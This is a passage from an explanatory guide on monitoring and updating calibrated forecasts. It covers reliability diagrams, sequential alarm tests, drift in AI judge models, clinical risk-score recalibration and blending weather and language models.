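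Real forecasts can lose information while staying calibrated. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* applied the same split to UK temperature forecasts. Resolution generally fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, but miscalibration showed no clear trend. Monitoring only calibration would have shown little difference between a one-day forecast and a five-day one.

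Now suppose the provider replaces the assistant's model with a calibrated one. It is right on 45 of the 50 answers it gives with 90 percent confidence and on 30 of the 50 it gives with 60 percent. The raw output has a Brier score of 0.165, the old correction scores 0.190, and the baseline, which always uses the old average of 60 percent, scores 0.210. The corrected output still beats the baseline and scores better than it did before the upgrade, so only the comparison with the raw output shows that the correction is now doing harm.

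Scoring both outputs on the same answers also makes the comparison more precise, because chance variation in which answers were right affects both scores. In this example, the difference is two standard errors from zero after about 140 checked answers. Reaching that point with separate batches would take about 440 answers in each.

### Reading the diagrams and splitting the results

A reliability diagram groups forecasts by stated probability and plots the observed frequency in each group against that probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If the points at high confidence lie below it, the model is overconfident there. If the points form a flat line, outcomes don't depend on the stated probability, and no correction based on that probability alone will help. Small deviations mean little, because with 200 answers in ten equal groups, a group's observed accuracy typically varies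 by about 9 points through chance.

A rank histogram is the equivalent check for ensembles. For each case, the developer sorts the ensemble members and notes where the outcome falls among them. Over many cases, each position should occur equally often. A U shape means outcomes fall outside the ensemble too often, so its spread is too narrow. A hump in the middle means the spread is too wide. If the valley forecasts are too cold, the outcomes pile up at the warm end. For a full probability distribution, the developer instead plots a histogram of the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values below the outcome.

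Opposite faults can cancel in these histograms. An ensemble that is too narrow in winter and too wide in summer produces a U-shaped histogram in winter and a hump-shaped one in summer, but the histogram for the whole year may look flat. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) warns that biases from seasons, weather patterns and model updates can disappear this way, and recommends also tracking calibration over time.

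Testing each group separately can catch a fault that would be missed if the results were pooled. Li (2026, not the Li who tested restarts on announced dates), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a fall in quality confined to one topic and one measure of quality, such as the helpfulness of answers to creative requests. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall, even when a strong AI judge scored 30 percent of the answers. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected it with the same amount of judging.

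### How many outcomes an alarm needs

If the true coverage is 90 percent, the coverage observed in 100 independent cases has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. A fall to 80 percent is a little over three standard errors. Suppose the developer raises an alarm whenever a batch of 100 cases has 16 or more misses. The alarm will sound for 87 percent of batches if coverage has fallen to 80 percent, and for 4 percent of batches if it is still 90 percent.

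Detecting a fall to 85 percent just as clearly takes about 400 cases, because halving the difference quadruples the number of cases needed. If a group makes up a twentieth of all cases, the developer has to wait for about 2,000 cases to get 100 from that group. Errors that persist from day to day increase the number needed further.

The 4 percent false-alarm rate applies to a single batch. With a new batch every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 39 percent, and checking more often raises it further. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that someone who tests calibration daily at the usual 5 percent level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. After each new observation, Li reran a standard test on a moving window of recent ones. The test raised an alarm in 75 percent of the streams in which nothing had changed.

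### Tests that allow constant checking

Sequential tests solve this problem by treating the evidence as a bet. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that coverage is still at least 90 percent. Each miss doubles the stake, and each hit multiplies it by 8/9. If coverage is exactly 90 percent, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The developer raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

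In 1939 Jean Ville published a proof that, in a bet like this, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the stake after every case, for years, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole period. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid and the stake an e-value. To monitor 20 groups and keep the overall chance of a false alarm within 5 percent, the developer can wait for the stake in any one group to reach 400 before raising an alarm.

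If coverage is 80 percent from the start, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 70 cases. If coverage is 88 percent, the stake tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. The developer should therefore choose the bet to suit the smallest fall in coverage that matters. A long stable period also slows the alarm. After 100 cases at 90 percent coverage, the stake has typically shrunk to about a fortieth of its initial value, and a fall to 80 percent then takes about 150 cases to detect. Farran's method avoids much of this delay by dividing the initial stake among bets that start at every possible date.

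Farran bets on the PIT values, so the test responds to any lasting change in calibration, including overconfidence that leaves accuracy unchanged. In 10,000 simulated streams, it raised a false alarm in 3.8 percent and detected the change in the other 96.2 percent. The average delay was 77 cases after an abrupt change, but 1,919 when the change began in a small part of the input space and spread. ADWIN, an older detector with an adjustable window, did better on this benchmark, with 0.9 percent false alarms and delays of 27 and 115 cases, but it has no guarantee for an unlimited stream. With default settings, four other common detectors raised false alarms in about 90 percent or more of the streams. Farran's test also raises an alarm when calibration improves, so the developer has to look at the histogram before acting. Seasonal changes could also trigger it, because it assumes nothing varies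 in normal operation.

Testing for a shift by comparing new cases with past ones also requires choosing which past cases to use. If the test keeps adding recent cases to the reference set, the changed cases gradually start to look normal. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, therefore keep the reference set fixed and adjust the test for the repeated use of the same cases. They also prove that the size of a fixed reference set limits the power of any test that makes no assumptions about the data, so no such test can make up for a small reference set.

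Many changes in the data are harmless, so a developer may want an alarm only when losses rise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when the average loss since deployment has clearly exceeded its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. At each step, the monitor receives one case with a true label and 15 labelled by another model. It uses the true labels to estimate and remove the other model's bias.

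They tested the monitor on a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. The true average loss crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 when it also used labels from a model, compared with 530 when it used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450. Even then, the system had run beyond its limit for at least 170 steps, partly because the good early results stay in the average.

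### When the judge changes

These tests depend on reliable measurements of the outcomes. Thermometers rarely change without notice, but many AI developers use another language model to judge answers, and its provider may update it at any time. Scores could then fall because the answers got worse or because the judging model became stricter.

Li's remedy is to have the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of items that people have already graded. A sequential test checks for changes in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones. Changes in the monitored product can't affect this gap, so a change in it indicates that the judge has changed. With 200 such items and one regrading for every five answers, the test detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. On the assistant answers, it typically took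 about 500 answers to detect the switch.

The human-graded items have to reveal a change in the judge before the main monitor attributes that change to the product. In one test with an artificially stricter judge, Li used only 50 human-graded items and regraded one for every 20 answers. The monitor then attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

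### How a correction can hide a failing model

An adaptive correction can hide the fact that a model is getting worse. Suppose a fault makes the valley model's cold bias grow by 0.01 degrees a day. A decaying average with a weight of 0.02 lags behind the bias by only about half a degree. After 300 days the bias has doubled from 3 degrees to 6, but the corrected forecasts look almost as good as before. If someone then repairs the fault overnight, the corrected forecasts become about 2.5 degrees too warm.

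With adaptive intervals, the damage appears as greater width instead of lower coverage. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives an example in which a language model outputs a set of options that should contain the right answer 90 percent of the time. When the questions shifted towards philosophy, an adaptive rule kept the miss rate at 10.7 percent by including almost nine of the ten options on average. A fixed rule included 5.65 options and missed the right answer 48.6 percent of the time. The adaptive rule worked as intended, but users learn very little from a set that contains nine of the ten options.

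The developer should therefore log the raw output, the corrected output, the coefficients in use, the model version and the outcome once it is known. The raw output often can't be reconstructed afterward, as in the earlier example where isotonic regression turned raw confidences of 70 and 80 percent both into 68 percent. The raw score, the size of the correction and the average width of the intervals each need a separate alarm. An alarm on the size of the correction requires no extra labels. In the valley example, it could have sounded when the correction passed 4 degrees.

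### Choosing the smallest update that the data support

Hospitals have long had to repair risk scores using only a few new patient outcomes. Often a score still ranks patients well while its probabilities drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent between 2001 and 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent.

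The simplest repair, called recalibrating the intercept, adds a constant to every patient's log-odds, as A does in Platt scaling. If high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low, the hospital also adjusts the slope, B. The most complex repair refits the whole model, with a new coefficient for every predictor. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* applied the first two repairs to a model that predicts lung damage from radiotherapy. A new intercept almost eliminated the error in average risk, and a new slope then removed the remaining error in slope. Neither changed how well the model ranked patients.

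Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared these options for predicting death within a year of a lung transplant in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They fitted a model to 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009, then applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015. Mortality fell from 17.8 to 13.2 percent between the two periods. Each quarter of the later period had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. For each strategy, they updated the model using one quarter's patients and predicted outcomes for the next quarter's patients.

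| Strategy | Coefficients changed per update | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| New intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 |
| Statistical test chooses the update | 7.2 on average | 0.116 | 0.575 |
| Refit the whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 |

Refitting the model with only four deaths per coefficient did no better than leaving it alone. When each refit used two years of data, the Brier score improved to 0.113, the same as with a new intercept.

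Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2 percent would have scored about 0.115, which is better than the original model and only slightly worse than the best corrections. This baseline has the advantage of hindsight, since the average is calculated from the outcomes themselves, but the comparison shows that the model's predictions were of little use for identifying who would die.

*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes the test in the fourth row, a closed testing procedure that chooses among options from no update to a full refit. It first checks whether a refitted model fits the new data significantly better than the original. If not, it keeps the original. Otherwise it chooses the simplest update that fits about as well as the refit. In the transplant data, the test made no change in half of the quarters but chose a full refit in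 five, each time on a single quarter's patients. Always updating the intercept gave better results. A developer with few outcomes should therefore limit which updates the test may choose.

Recent evidence supports this. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) used answers from 68,682 US students in five surveys between 2015 and 2023. The researchers fitted a score with 14 predictors to the 2015 survey to estimate which students had attempted suicide in the past year. In the four later surveys, the score's AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of them.

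They then updated the score with 250 to 4,000 labelled answers from each later survey, repeating each experiment 50 times. With 250 labels, which would include about 25 attempts, a new intercept beat a full refit in all 50 repetitions, and refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04. Updating the intercept alone still took a fair amount of data. It met their standard for close calibration in 76 to 88 percent of repetitions with 1,000 labels and in at least 92 percent with 2,000. The score identified suicide attempts that students had already made, so the study shows how many labels an update needs, not how well anyone can predict future attempts.

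It is best not to update a model when nothing has changed. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated patients with a constant risk and found that the model was better calibrated without updates than with any of the updating methods. Updating only when monitoring shows a need can be enough. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* cites a kidney-injury model that, with one refit and two recalibrations over six years, stayed better calibrated than the original.

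Frequent retraining can also improve predictions. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a Brier score of 0.113 for a model retrained every week and 0.123 for one that was never updated. But the intercept of the model that was never updated had drifted by about 0.3, which a single coefficient could have corrected, so these scores don't show that full retraining was necessary.

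A developer correcting an AI system's confidence in the same order would adjust the constant first, then the slope, then the terms for question type and other predictors. The developer should adopt each step only after tests on new cases show that it helps.

### When to withdraw the correction

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises recent shift detectors because they aren't connected to any plan for responding to an alarm. A developer can settle the response in advance:

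| Scores on new cases | Response |
|---|---|
| Corrected output beats raw output and baseline, with no alarm | Keep the correction |
| Corrected output still beats both, but calibration has slipped | Make the smallest update that removes the error |
| Raw output beats corrected output | Withdraw the correction and show the raw output until a refit does better |
| Baseline beats both | Refit, and if that fails, show the average frequency or no number at all |

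A team also needs to fix the thresholds beforehand, or it will be tempted to explain away bad results. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends that intensive-care units check the intercept, the slope and the ratio of observed to expected deaths every quarter, and refit the Platt scaling when any of them falls outside a set range.

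A developer can withdraw the correction for a single group. If it fails only on legal questions, the developer can show raw confidence for those and keep the correction elsewhere. The developer should keep running the withdrawn correction without showing its output, to see when it would help again. After a sudden large failure, the developer should check for a broken data feed or an unannounced upgrade before refitting.

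### Blending models as insurance

A weather service that relies on one model has few alternatives when that model fails. Services often blend several models, for example by averaging their forecasts. Suppose two models forecast 18 and 22 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 25. Their squared errors are 49 and 9, an average of 29. The blended forecast of 20 degrees has a squared error of 25, which is lower than that average. The 22-degree forecast was more accurate than the blend, but nobody knew beforehand which model would do better.

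The gain of 4 comes from the disagreement between the models. For two forecasts with weights w and 1 − w,

squared error of blend = weighted average of squared errors − w(1 − w) × (difference between forecasts)².

If both models had forecast 18 degrees, blending would have gained nothing. The CRPS of a blend of probability forecasts follows the same pattern.

*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* tested a blend of the Met Office's detailed UK ensemble and the ensemble version of AIFS, ECMWF's AI model. The more accurate of the two at each lead time got 80 percent of the weight. From November 2024 to January 2025, the blend's temperature forecasts were more accurate than those of either model alone at every lead time from one to five days. The UK ensemble was more accurate than AIFS up to day four, so adding AIFS improved the forecast even at lead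 times where it was the weaker model.

Blending the UK ensemble with ECMWF's physics ensemble worked about as well as blending it with ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS, so the benefit did not come from using AI as such. Blending the two ECMWF ensembles with each other gave worse forecasts at almost all lead times. That was mainly because this blend left out the most accurate model, but disagreement between the two ECMWF models also helped less. At two days ahead, it reduced the CRPS by about 9 percent, compared with about 12 percent for the UK ensemble and AIFS. The study suggests this is because AIFS learned from ERA5, which ECMWF made with its physics model. Blending all three ensembles gave the best results. The weights were chosen using the same months used for scoring, which makes the blends look slightly better than they are.

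A blend needs its own correction, because averaging calibrated forecasts doesn't necessarily give a calibrated result. In the study, applying EMOS before blending improved the forecasts, and applying it again afterward improved them further, especially at short lead times.

The study did not test what happens when a model breaks down. If a model with 80 percent of the weight in a fixed-weight average suddenly runs 10 degrees too cold, the blend will be 8 degrees too cold. The median of three models is safer. If they forecast 19, 20 and 35 degrees, the average is 24.7 but the median is 20. The developer should also monitor each model separately and be ready to set its weight to zero.

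None of this helps when the models fail together. If three language models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions, at least two will be wrong on 2.8 percent of questions if their errors are independent, and on 10 percent if they all miss the same ones. Models that learned from the same text are likely to share its mistakes and gaps, so three models trained before an election may all name the previous president as the current one. Buying them from different companies doesn't prevent this, just as AIFS shares some of the physics model's behaviour even though it works very differently.

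Developers can measure how much two models' errors overlap on answers they have already checked. If each model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, both would be wrong on about 10 if their errors were independent. Some extra overlap is normal because certain questions are hard for every model. But if both are wrong on 60, the second model is a poor check on the first, and a different kind of source, such as a database of current facts, would be a better one.
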